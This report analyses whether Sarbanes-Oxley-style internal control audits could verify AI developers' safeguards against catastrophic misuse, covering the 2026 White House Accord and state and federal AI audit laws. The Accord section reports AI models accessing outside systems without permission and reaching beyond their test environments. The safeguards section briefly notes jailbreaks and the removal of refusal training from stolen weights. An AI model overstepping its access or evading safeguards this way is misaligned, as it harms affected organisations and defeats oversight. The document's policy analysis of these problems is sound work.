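# Can Sarbanes-Oxley-style audits of internal control assure AI developers' safeguards against catastrophic misuse?

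## How Section 404 audits work, and which AI safeguards are in question

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a US federal law on corporate accounting and auditing. Section 404 of the act covers internal control, which means the checks, approvals, records and lines of responsibility a company uses to keep its work in order. Every year the managers of a public company must judge whether their controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an outside accounting firm must also give its own opinion. In 2026 leading AI developers promised a similar arrangement for their safety controls in the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. It has the same parts: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee.

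Such an audit could check the claims of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, that they have safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause mass harm, for example with biological or chemical weapons or large cyberattacks. Outsiders mostly have to take developers' word about these safeguards. Before 2002, investors were in much the same position with the controls behind company accounts.

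### Enron, WorldCom and the text of Section 404

The energy-trading company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after years of hiding debt in partnerships it kept off its balance sheet. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had booked about $3.8 billion of running costs as investments, which made losses look like profits. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had audited both companies. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of public companies and inspects their work. In *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, his testimony to Congress, Cunningham (2025), a governance scholar who wants Section 404 cut back, says the law was written in panic and replaced a decade of gradual reform, but still calls it a prompt and effective response to the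 scandals.

Before Section 404, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 already required companies with US-traded shares to keep accurate books and maintain accounting controls. Auditors studied those controls only to decide how much to check the figures. If the controls were poor, they tested more transactions but did not tell the public. In *A Layperson’s Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)*, a PCAOB board member explained in 2006 that auditors would "audit around" the flaws, which gave the company no reason to fix them. Section 404 required both the company and its auditor to publish what they found.

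Section 404(a) requires a company's annual report to contain an internal control report, in which managers accept responsibility for adequate controls over financial reporting and assess whether those controls were effective at the end of the fiscal year. Section 404(b) requires the accounting firm that audits the company's financial statements to "attest to, and report on" management's assessment. An attestation is an independent practitioner's written conclusion on whether a claim meets stated criteria. The act forbids making the attestation a separate engagement, so the same firm examines both the financial statements and the controls.

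Under Section 404(b), auditors test a company's internal controls themselves. Read alone, that section might have let them confirm only that management had assessed the controls sensibly. But Section 103 of the act directs the PCAOB to require a report on the auditor's own testing, including the findings and any material weakness. Some people disputed this point in the early years, according to the PCAOB guide. If audits of AI developers worked the same way, the auditor would have to do more than read the developer's safety report and ask how its staff had compiled it.

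### Who is exempt

All companies that file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), apart from a few special types such as registered investment funds, must provide the management assessment. Far fewer must also provide the auditor's attestation. Congress exempted the smallest companies in 2010 and many newly listed ones in 2012, and the SEC exempted companies with low revenue in 2020. Whether a company needs the attestation depends mainly on its public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. The thresholds below for entering each category are based on Skadden's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of the Filer Status Framework* (2026) and the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026).

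| Public float | Annual revenue | Auditor's attestation under 404(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $75 million | Any | No |
| $75 million to less than $700 million | Less than $100 million | No |
| $75 million to less than $700 million | $100 million or more | Yes, unless an "emerging growth company" |
| $700 million or more | Any | Yes |

An emerging growth company is in roughly its first five years after listing, has annual revenue below $1.235 billion, and has borrowed only a limited amount. It loses that status if it becomes a large company, as defined in the table's last row. The attestation requirement applies to a company of any size only after it has reported to the SEC for 12 months and filed one annual report. In 2024, 51.9 percent of reporting companies were in the exempt "non-accelerated" category.

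In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt many more companies by requiring the attestation only from those that have a public float of $2 billion or more and have reported for at least 60 months. The SEC's fact sheet on the proposal, *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), estimates that 19.2 percent of companies would still need the attestation, and that they hold 93.5 percent of total public float. Because of the waiting period, a frontier AI developer of any size that listed its shares under the proposed rules could go five years without an auditor's opinion on its financial controls. A private company that files no reports with the SEC does not have to provide either the assessment or the attestation.

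### The COSO framework

Under *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for these audits, the auditor should judge whether internal control is effective using the same recognised control framework that management used. For most US companies this is the framework of the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of accounting and finance associations that first issued it in 1992 and revised it in 2013. The framework sorts a company's objectives into operations, reporting, and compliance with laws and regulations.

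A single control can serve all three of the framework's kinds of objective. For example, before a company pays a supplier, a clerk compares the invoice with the original order and the warehouse's delivery note. A manager who cannot add new suppliers to the system then approves the payment. As a result, the company avoids paying for goods that never came (operations), the expenses in its accounts are real (reporting), and an employee will find it harder to disguise a bribe as a purchase (compliance).

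Under COSO, effective control requires more than the check itself. The framework has five components, which the 2013 version spells out in 17 principles. The principles, listed in a summary by KPMG, a large accounting firm, are shortened below, with the invoice check beside them.

| Component | Principles | Around the invoice check |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | 1. Integrity and ethical values. 2. A board independent of management that oversees control. 3. Clear structures and authority. 4. Competent people. 5. Accountability for control duties. | Nobody senior leans on the clerk to pay a friend's firm. The clerk knows the job and answers for it. |
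| Risk assessment | 6. Objectives clear enough to identify risks. 7. Analysis of those risks. 8. Attention to fraud. 9. Attention to significant change. | Someone has worked out how a false invoice could get through, and thinks again when the company changes its software. |
| Control activities | 10. Controls that bring risks down to acceptable levels. 11. General controls over technology. 12. Policies, and procedures that put them into action. | The comparison and the approval, a written rule that demands both, and limits on who can edit supplier records. |
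| Information and communication | 13. Relevant, good-quality information. 14. Communication inside the organisation. 15. Communication with outsiders. | The delivery note reaches the clerk in time. Suppliers know whom to tell about a suspicious request. |
| Monitoring activities | 16. Evaluations of whether the components are present and working. 17. Prompt reports of deficiencies to people who can correct them. | Internal auditors recheck a batch of paid invoices and take the failures to the finance chief and, if need be, the board. |

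Almost nothing in the middle column is specific to money. A company can ask the same questions about a request for help in growing a dangerous pathogen as about a false invoice: who owns the risk, which action is meant to stop it, who checks that the action happens, and who is told when it does not.

Section 404 covers much less than COSO. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) describes control over financial reporting as only one element of internal control, and it is the only element that Section 404 covers. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta both develop frontier models and are publicly listed, so each receives an auditor's opinion on its controls every year. That opinion concerns matters such as how the company records advertising revenue, not whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon.

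COSO also lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable, since Principle 10 refers to reducing risks to "acceptable levels" without defining them. In financial reporting the company has little freedom here, because generally accepted accounting principles define correct accounts, and a control fails when it could let a material departure from them through. No equivalent rules specify how much help with a pathogen is too much, or how often a filter may fail to block it. An AI developer could therefore satisfy all 17 principles in form while aiming at a very low standard of safety.

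### From risk assessment to signed opinion

Auditors call the Section 404 audit "integrated" because one firm examines the controls and the financial statements together. The auditor first asks what could go wrong in each important account, and directs most effort to the places where a serious error or fraud is most likely. The auditor then works down from company-wide controls, such as the board's oversight, to particular ones, and selects those that address the risks. Redundant controls can usually go untested. In a walkthrough, the auditor next follows a single transaction, such as a supplier's invoice, from its arrival to its place in the accounts, using the same documents and systems as the staff and asking them questions. After that the auditor tests the selected controls, often on a sample of the occasions when they should have operated. The auditor grades any failings by how likely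 they are to let a misstatement through and how large it could be. The most serious grade is "material weakness", and a single one requires the auditor to give an adverse opinion. Finally, the auditor weighs all the evidence and signs the report.

The tests assess a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness. Design effectiveness is whether the control would achieve its objective if it worked as specified. Operating effectiveness is whether it did work as specified, performed by someone able and authorised to do it. If the manager who approves payments can also add suppliers to the system, the design is flawed, because that manager could invent a supplier and approve its invoices, and the paperwork might look perfect. If the duties are properly separated but the clerk stamps invoices on busy Fridays without opening the delivery notes, the control is well designed but does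 not operate effectively.

Under the PCAOB standard, asking staff is never enough by itself to establish either property. Repeating the control, in this case by matching the papers again, ordinarily gives the strongest evidence. The auditor also may not infer that a control works from a lack of errors in the accounts, and must test it directly. This rule matters for AI too. A developer whose models have contributed to no known catastrophe may have excellent safeguards, or may not have faced a capable attacker yet, and we can't tell which from its clean record.

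A clean audit opinion is a short, standardised statement that, on a particular date and judged by named criteria, the company's controls over its financial reporting were effective "in all material respects". A good control system gives the company reasonable assurance, meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence, that its financial statements are reliable. The audit in turn gives the auditor reasonable assurance that the system has no material weakness. A clean opinion on controls therefore does not guarantee that the accounts are right, and a material weakness can exist even when the accounts contain no material error.

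The auditor's report must also warn readers that controls may miss misstatements and may become less effective after the date of the opinion. According to the standard, controls can fail because people make mistakes, colleagues collude, and managers override the rules they wrote. The standard also allows a control to count as effective even if it doesn't work every time. This is sensible for invoices, since one unmatched bill for office chairs will not mislead an investor. It is much less obviously sensible for a control meant to stop an AI model from helping a user make a pathogen, because one failure with the wrong user might be enough to cause a disaster.

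### The safeguards developers claim

Frontier developers point to six main kinds of safeguard against catastrophic misuse, and some resemble the invoice check much more closely than others.

Before anyone uses a model, its developer trains it to decline dangerous requests, such as one for the steps to make a nerve agent, while still answering harmless questions about chemistry. This refusal training builds a tendency into the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It fits awkwardly with what auditors call a control, which is a defined action by a person or a machine, meant to prevent or detect a particular failure. An auditor can confirm that the training happened, but when someone makes a dangerous request, there is no separate step to observe, only the model's answer. Users also get past refusals with disguised or reworded requests, known as jailbreaks.

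Misuse filters are easier to classify as controls. They are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that screen the user's request, the main model's answer, or both, and block the exchange if it looks like work on a weapon. The developer chooses how sensitive to make them. A more sensitive filter stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate users, such as microbiology students. Like the clerk's comparison, a filter is a defined step that should run every time and can leave a record.

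User vetting is the most familiar safeguard on the list, since banks have long run similar checks on new customers. A vaccine laboratory or computer-security firm may have good reason to want answers that the developer withholds from the public. The developer's staff check who applicants are and what they intend to do, then give those who pass access to a less restricted version of the model.

Monitoring and account bans take effect after the exchange. Software flags suspicious activity, employees review it, and the developer closes accounts or alerts the authorities. This can reveal a pattern that no single request would show, such as one weapons project split among twenty accounts. Auditors would class it as a detective control rather than a preventive one. In accounting, the two can often substitute for each other, because a company that finds a wrong figure before publishing its accounts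 can correct it without harm to investors. But a developer that detects misuse after a user has learned something dangerous cannot take the knowledge back, and can only hope to act before the user does.

Weight security protects the model from theft by outsiders or employees. Developers restrict who can access the weights, encrypt them, limit how much data can leave the computers that hold them, and screen staff. Filters, vetting and monitoring depend on weight security because they run on the developer's systems and don't apply to a stolen copy. The copy keeps its refusal training, but a thief with some skill can remove it through further training.

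The accounting rules contain a near precedent for weight security. The PCAOB's definition of control over financial reporting includes preventing, or detecting in time, the unauthorised "acquisition, use, or disposition" of a company's assets, and model weights are surely among a frontier developer's most valuable assets. But the definition covers only losses that could have a material effect on the financial statements. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so even a serious theft could cause no immediate change to the developer's books.

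Release decisions are the last kind of safeguard. Before launching a model, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities, compares the results with thresholds it has set for itself, and decides whether to release the model, with which safeguards, and to whom. It also decides whether to publish the weights for anyone to download, which permanently gives up most of the other protections. Auditors would recognise this as a control in which senior people make a judgment, on evidence, under a written policy. They would also see the danger that those people usually have commercial reasons to launch and enough authority to overrule anyone who objects.

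Of these six safeguards, user vetting is one that an auditor could readily give an opinion on. The auditor can pull the files of approved customers and see whether staff checked identities and purposes as the policy required, much as a financial auditor pulls paid invoices. A reader of that opinion would learn that staff followed the procedure. The files can't show whether the procedure would turn away a patient group with a convincing front company, because that depends on how the procedure is designed.

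## What current law and the 2026 commitments require of AI developers

No US law yet requires an AI developer to let an outside auditor examine its safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Illinois will require it from 2028, and six companies have told the White House they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. Sarbanes-Oxley applies to these safeguards only indirectly.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley reaches

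Section 404 covers only financial reporting, so a misuse filter matters under it only insofar as it affects the company's accounts. If a terrorist group used a listed developer's model in an attack and the victims sued, accounting rules would require the developer to record a loss once the loss was probable and the developer could reasonably estimate it. The auditor might then test whether the legal department tells the accountants about lawsuits and how the accountants estimate the loss, but would not assess whether the filter should have stopped the attack.

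Section 302 of the act extends beyond financial information. It requires a public company's chief executive and finance chief to certify every quarterly and annual report and to take responsibility for what the SEC calls "disclosure controls and procedures". These are the arrangements for getting information the company must publish to the people who decide on publication in time to meet its deadlines. If an intruder copies a listed developer's model weights, the security team needs a way to alert the executives and lawyers, because since 2023 the SEC has required companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material.

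First American Financial, a title insurer, paid $487,616 in 2021 to settle an SEC case about a failure of this kind. Its security staff had known for months about a flaw that exposed more than 800 million document images, but nobody had told the executives who made the company's public statements about it. Section 302 required First American to have a way of reporting such information to its executives, but did not require it to fix the flaw. A developer with weak safeguards could therefore have excellent disclosure controls, and no outside auditor has to give an opinion on those controls.

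The SEC once tried to apply rules on accounting controls to cybersecurity, but a court rejected the attempt. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks, and in 2020 investigators found that Russian state hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. The SEC sued the company and its security chief in 2023, partly under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which requires "internal accounting controls" that, among other things, allow access to company assets only with management's authorisation. The SEC argued that source code and databases were assets, and that weak passwords and loose access rights therefore broke the rule.

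In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal district court in Manhattan dismissed that claim. He held that the phrase covers controls over financial accounting, and he warned that the SEC's reading would let it regulate the padlocks on a company's storage sheds. He also dismissed a claim about disclosure controls, because SolarWinds had a system for rating security incidents and escalating serious ones, and misjudging two incidents did not show that the system was defective. But he let a fraud claim go ahead over a statement on the company's website. The SEC said the statement described much better password and access practices than internal documents did. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case, on terms that prevent it from bringing the same claims again. No appeals court reviewed the ruling.

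The obvious argument for bringing weight security under Sarbanes-Oxley is the SEC's failed argument about source code, applied to model weights. One district judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the PCAOB's definition of control still mentions unauthorised use of assets. Even so, a regulator that wants auditors to examine weight security would do better to ask for a new law than to stretch Sarbanes-Oxley to cover it. The fraud claim is the part of the case that should worry developers, because many of them publish detailed accounts of their safeguards.

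### What changes when a developer goes public

In its 2026 IPO prospectus, Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, according to a Reuters report summarised in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The company adds that errors, misalignment or security exploits could do more real-world harm because its models can act autonomously.

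A warning of this kind is not audited, but a company can be held legally liable for its prospectus. People who buy shares in the offering can sue over a material untrue statement or a misleading omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose a developer claimed in its prospectus that its filters blocked nearly all requests for help with weapons, while its own tests showed that they missed a third. If the share price fell when this became known, the developer would face a serious risk of liability.

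After listing, Anthropic's executives must sign the Section 302 certifications every quarter, and its annual report must describe how it manages cybersecurity risk. The stock exchange will require an audit committee of independent directors. Management's assessment under Section 404(a) starts with the second annual report. Anthropic has too much revenue to count as an emerging growth company, so under the current rules the auditor's opinion should start then too, although the SEC's 2026 proposal could delay it for years. None of these rules requires anyone to test a misuse filter, but going public increases the company's liability for false claims about safeguards and creates a board committee and a habit of documentation that a safety audit could use.

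### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which also train large models, did not sign. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the accord's wording. The accord commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits", and each layer has a close counterpart in a listed company.

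| Layer of the Accord | Counterpart in financial reporting | What the Accord leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways | Management's controls | A published assessment by management, as in Section 404(a) |
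| An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes problems | Internal audit | A rule against the team checking controls it built |
| An independent external "auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" | The accounting firm that gives the Section 404(b) opinion | A definition of "independent", a standard form of opinion, and an inspector like the PCAOB |
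| An independent board committee that oversees the other three, receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes problems | The audit committee | A duty to tell the public what the committee learns |

According to the Accord, its four layers together will give the public confidence in the technology, but none of them requires the company to publish the auditor's findings. A company could therefore carry out all four and outsiders would still have to rely on its own account. Section 404, by contrast, requires both management and the auditor to report publicly.

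The Accord also overlaps only partly with safeguards against misuse. Much of its first layer concerns what models do on their own, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this wording to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. The list includes biosecurity and chemical threats, so a misuse filter for weapons questions probably counts. It does not include user vetting, account bans or the protection of model weights. "Cybersecurity" is listed, but seemingly as an area in which to monitor the models rather than a duty to protect the company's own computers. An auditor who followed the Accord's wording strictly might therefore never check weight security.

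The Accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December 2026 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The statement lists SpaceX where the Accord had xAI.

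This order is awkward for an auditor, because the companies are to hire one a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditor will presumably test them against. An auditor would normally want to see the standards before accepting the work, because they determine whether it can reach a conclusion. The phrase "internal standards" also suggests that each company will write its own, although the signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared ones. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. As far as public reports show, none of the six companies had named an auditor by the first week of December.

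The Accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. A company that falsely announced a clean audit might still face a claim under ordinary consumer-protection or securities law, but one that missed its audit deadline without saying so would break no rule that the Accord creates.

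### California and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies most heavily to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the developer decides that a model could be dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a false statement about compliance.

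SB 53 does not require an audit. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting the law into practice, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own risk management while giving government bodies power to verify the companies' claims. For now the state relies mostly on published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers.

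Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law on 6 July 2026 that adds the missing audit requirement. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act uses the same thresholds as SB 53 and, from 1 January 2028, requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party to audit it each year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with all the act's obligations. But under the bill text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the audit covers the section on frameworks and transparency reports, not the separate section on reporting safety incidents.

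The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material departures, and give a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. This audit requirement is the closest thing in current US law to a Section 404 for AI safeguards, and it goes beyond the Accord by requiring a public report.

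But the developer writes the framework the auditor checks. The act lists the subjects the framework must cover but sets no minimum level of protection for most of them, so an auditor could truthfully report substantial compliance by a company that committed to very little in its framework.

The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk also has a gap in its coverage of cyberattacks. It covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons if the harm could reach more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. It therefore seems to exclude a criminal gang directing a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, although that is plainly catastrophic misuse. California's definition has the same gap. A developer's framework may go further than the law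 requires, in which case the auditor would check the additional commitments too.

California legislated on auditing again on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors but do not require any audits. AB 1405 defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs around an AI model to comply with state law. The state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that day nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering.

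*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires auditors to report whether the company followed its own internal safety standards and what they could not assess, including any material gaps in evidence or access. Licensed accountants can meet most of these duties by following their profession's attestation standards, which should make it easier for accounting firms to enter the market. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose registration, and the state can refer the case to the attorney general.

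The companion law, SB 813, gives the state until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the scheme voluntary. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) confirms that no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo a covered audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, a past audit counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI backed both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

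The two laws could still affect audits under the Accord. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the controls that carry out a framework are arguably "necessary for compliance with state law". If so, anyone auditing those controls for the Accord from 2029 would need to register in California and follow the state's reporting rules, even though no California law ordered the audit. The definition would not cover safeguards that are outside a developer's framework and that no state law requires.

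### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Congress has passed no equivalent law, but the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would create two levels of audit. A developer would count as "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would then need a yearly audit, much like the one in Illinois, that covers compliance with its own framework and assesses its internal controls.

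A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would have to judge whether the framework and the developer's other protections are adequate and whether the developer follows them. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Among other things, it would have to identify any "material weakness", a term the bill takes from financial auditing but does not define.

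The bill defines protections as "adequate" if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of both. An accountant can check a balance sheet against accounting principles, but a verifier applying this test would have to put some value on benefits such as cheaper software or faster drug research and weigh it against a small chance of an epidemic. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about the same company without either making an identifiable error.

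The bill does cover some misuse better than the state laws. It lists help with a "cyber weapon" next to help with biological and chemical weapons, so a human-directed cyberattack could count. It also treats any unauthorised access to model weights, or theft of them, as a reportable safety incident. California's law and the Illinois bill text require a report of such a breach only if it results in death or injury.

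A very large developer that failed to hire the verifier could be fined up to $1 million a day. A bad assessment would not lead to a fine by itself. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that is enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend the model. The verifier would have a reason to be candid, because it could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected. But victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for wilful misconduct, so it would face much less liability than financial auditors face from investors.

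The bill has not become law. Duball reported in September 2026 that Trump opposed federal legislation and that the Speaker of the House considered consensus on AI "elusive".

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate these models, reduce "systemic risks" such as help with weapons, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

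The code uses outside assessors mainly to test models. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The evaluators might try to get a model to explain how to make a pathogen, but they do not give an opinion on whether the company's controls worked throughout the year.

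The code's governance passages come closer to Section 404. A signatory makes a named person, such as its head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that its ways of assessing and reducing risk are adequate. An internal audit function supports that person, with outside assurance "as appropriate", so the company has considerable say over whether an outsider ever examines its controls. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine companies that breach the underlying duties up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that ignores the code must show that it meets the law in some other way, though breaking the code is not itself an offence.

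### Who must be audited

| Source of the duty | Who must be audited | On what | Against which criteria | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, Section 404(b) | Larger listed companies | Controls over financial reporting | A recognised control framework, usually COSO | SEC enforcement |
| White House Accord | The six signatories, by promise | Controls, monitoring and detection for frontier models | Minimum internal standards due by 31 January 2027 | None |
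| California SB 53 | Nobody | No audit, but large developers must publish and follow a framework | The developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation of the framework duties |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | If a company chooses a covered AI audit: controls needed to comply with state law | Widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | For auditors: removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |
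| Illinois act, from 2028 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the framework section, and internal controls | The act's requirements and the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed), yearly audit | "Large" developers | Compliance with the framework, and internal controls | The developer's own framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
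| FRONTIER Act (proposed), licensed verifier | "Very large" developers | Adequacy of the framework and other protections | Whether expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and possible suspension of a model |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign the safety chapter, with exceptions | Outside tests of models; outside assurance of controls only "as appropriate" | The code and the company's own risk criteria | None under the code; fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act |

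## Writing a safeguard claim that an auditor can test

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented frontier developer, claims on its website that its misuse filter stops serious help with biological weapons and that its model weights are safe from organised criminals. An auditor following the accounting profession's rules would have to refuse to give an opinion on either claim as worded, because Larkfield has not said what would make it true or false.

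### What an attestation needs before it starts

Accountants attest to many things besides financial accounts, and a misuse filter could be one of them. The PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a general US standard for attestation work, covers subjects as different as the floor area of a building and a company's compliance with the law. Its *AT Section 9101* applies the same rules to a defence contractor's written answers to a questionnaire.

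A private developer's accountant would normally use newer standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The main ones are AT-C 105, which covers concepts common to all attestations, and AT-C 205, which covers examinations, the most thorough kind of attestation. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA based both on an international standard, the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013).

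Under these standards, an attestation normally has a responsible party, a subject, a written claim and written criteria for judging that claim. Larkfield is plainly responsible for its filter. But if its model weights sit on rented computers, the cloud company controls the locks and guards, and Larkfield must either leave those out of its claim or show the auditor who is responsible for them.

As the responsible party, Larkfield must also have its own grounds for the claim. Under the PCAOB standard, it may not rely solely on the auditor's work, so it has to test the filter itself first, much as managers assess their own controls under Section 404(a).

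The criteria are the hardest part. AT Section 101 sets four tests for them, and AT-C 105 keeps those tests. The international standard sets five that largely match.

| US test | International test | What it requires | A criterion for Larkfield's filter that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Relevance | It bears on the subject and helps readers decide something | Requests blocked per day, a number that also rises when the filter wrongly blocks students |
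| Objectivity | Neutrality | It is free from bias | A pass mark that Larkfield chose after seeing the filter's score |
| Measurability | Reliability | Competent people who apply it get reasonably consistent results | "Serious help", with no definition |
| Completeness | Completeness | It omits nothing that would change the conclusion | A test in English only, when the filter is weaker in other languages |
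| No separate test | Understandability | The intended readers can follow it | A score on a benchmark that only Larkfield's staff know |

The PCAOB treats a qualitative criterion as measurable if competent people who use it would ordinarily reach materially similar results. An auditor could check this before taking the job by giving two biologists the same 200 answers from Larkfield's model and asking each to mark the ones that contain serious help.

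Raw agreement between the two biologists can be misleading, though, because some of it happens by chance. Suppose each marks 10 percent of the answers as serious. Even if they chose those answers at random, they would agree on about 82 percent of all answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 85 percent, Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance, is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A kappa that low would mean that "serious help" is too vague to audit.

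Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who finds the criteria unsuitable must first ask the client to fix them. If the client can't, the auditor must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. The same applies if the client restricts the auditor's work so tightly that no conclusion would be possible, for example by refusing all access to the systems that hold the weights.

Readers also need access to the criteria. This is a problem in biology because a precise definition of serious help might list the steps that matter most in making a pathogen, and nobody should publish that list. The PCAOB standard allows confidential criteria, but the auditor must then restrict the report to people who have access to them, such as Larkfield's board committee and a government agency.

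### Examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures

Accountants offer three main levels of service, and all three can produce a document that a press release might call an independent assessment.

In an examination, the auditor gathers enough evidence for reasonable assurance and gives a positive opinion, for example that Larkfield's claim is fairly stated in all material respects. Section 404 audits also provide reasonable assurance. In a review, the auditor does less work and reports only whether they found anything that suggests the claim is materially wrong. The international standard calls this limited assurance.

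With agreed-upon procedures, the auditor carries out specific steps and reports the findings without giving an opinion on the claim. The auditor might send the filter 500 requests from an agreed list and report that it blocked 488. The reader must then judge whether 488 is good and whether the list resembled anything a real attacker would try. Under ISAE 3000, such work does not count as assurance.

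You can't tell from the word "audit" which of these a developer has bought. In a letter to the PCAOB about its attestation standards, the Center for Audit Quality (2022) noted that even when a contract specifies an "audit", the parties may decide that agreed-upon procedures are enough. The White House Accord calls for "independent assessments" by an "auditor or evaluator" but doesn't specify a level, so Larkfield could arguably satisfy it with the list of 500 requests.

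Under the PCAOB standard, if a claim is so vague that competent people would reach different results, an auditor can neither examine it nor provide a lower level of service by reviewing it. Agreed-upon procedures avoid this problem only because the auditor draws no conclusion about "serious help".

### The rulebook that AI safety lacks

A Section 404 audit uses two sets of criteria, the COSO framework for the controls and generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) for the accounts. Under GAAP, a seller that receives $1,200 on 1 October for a one-year software subscription records only $300 of revenue by 31 December, because it still owes nine months of service. Any competent accountant will get the same answer, so an auditor can say what error a faulty control would let through.

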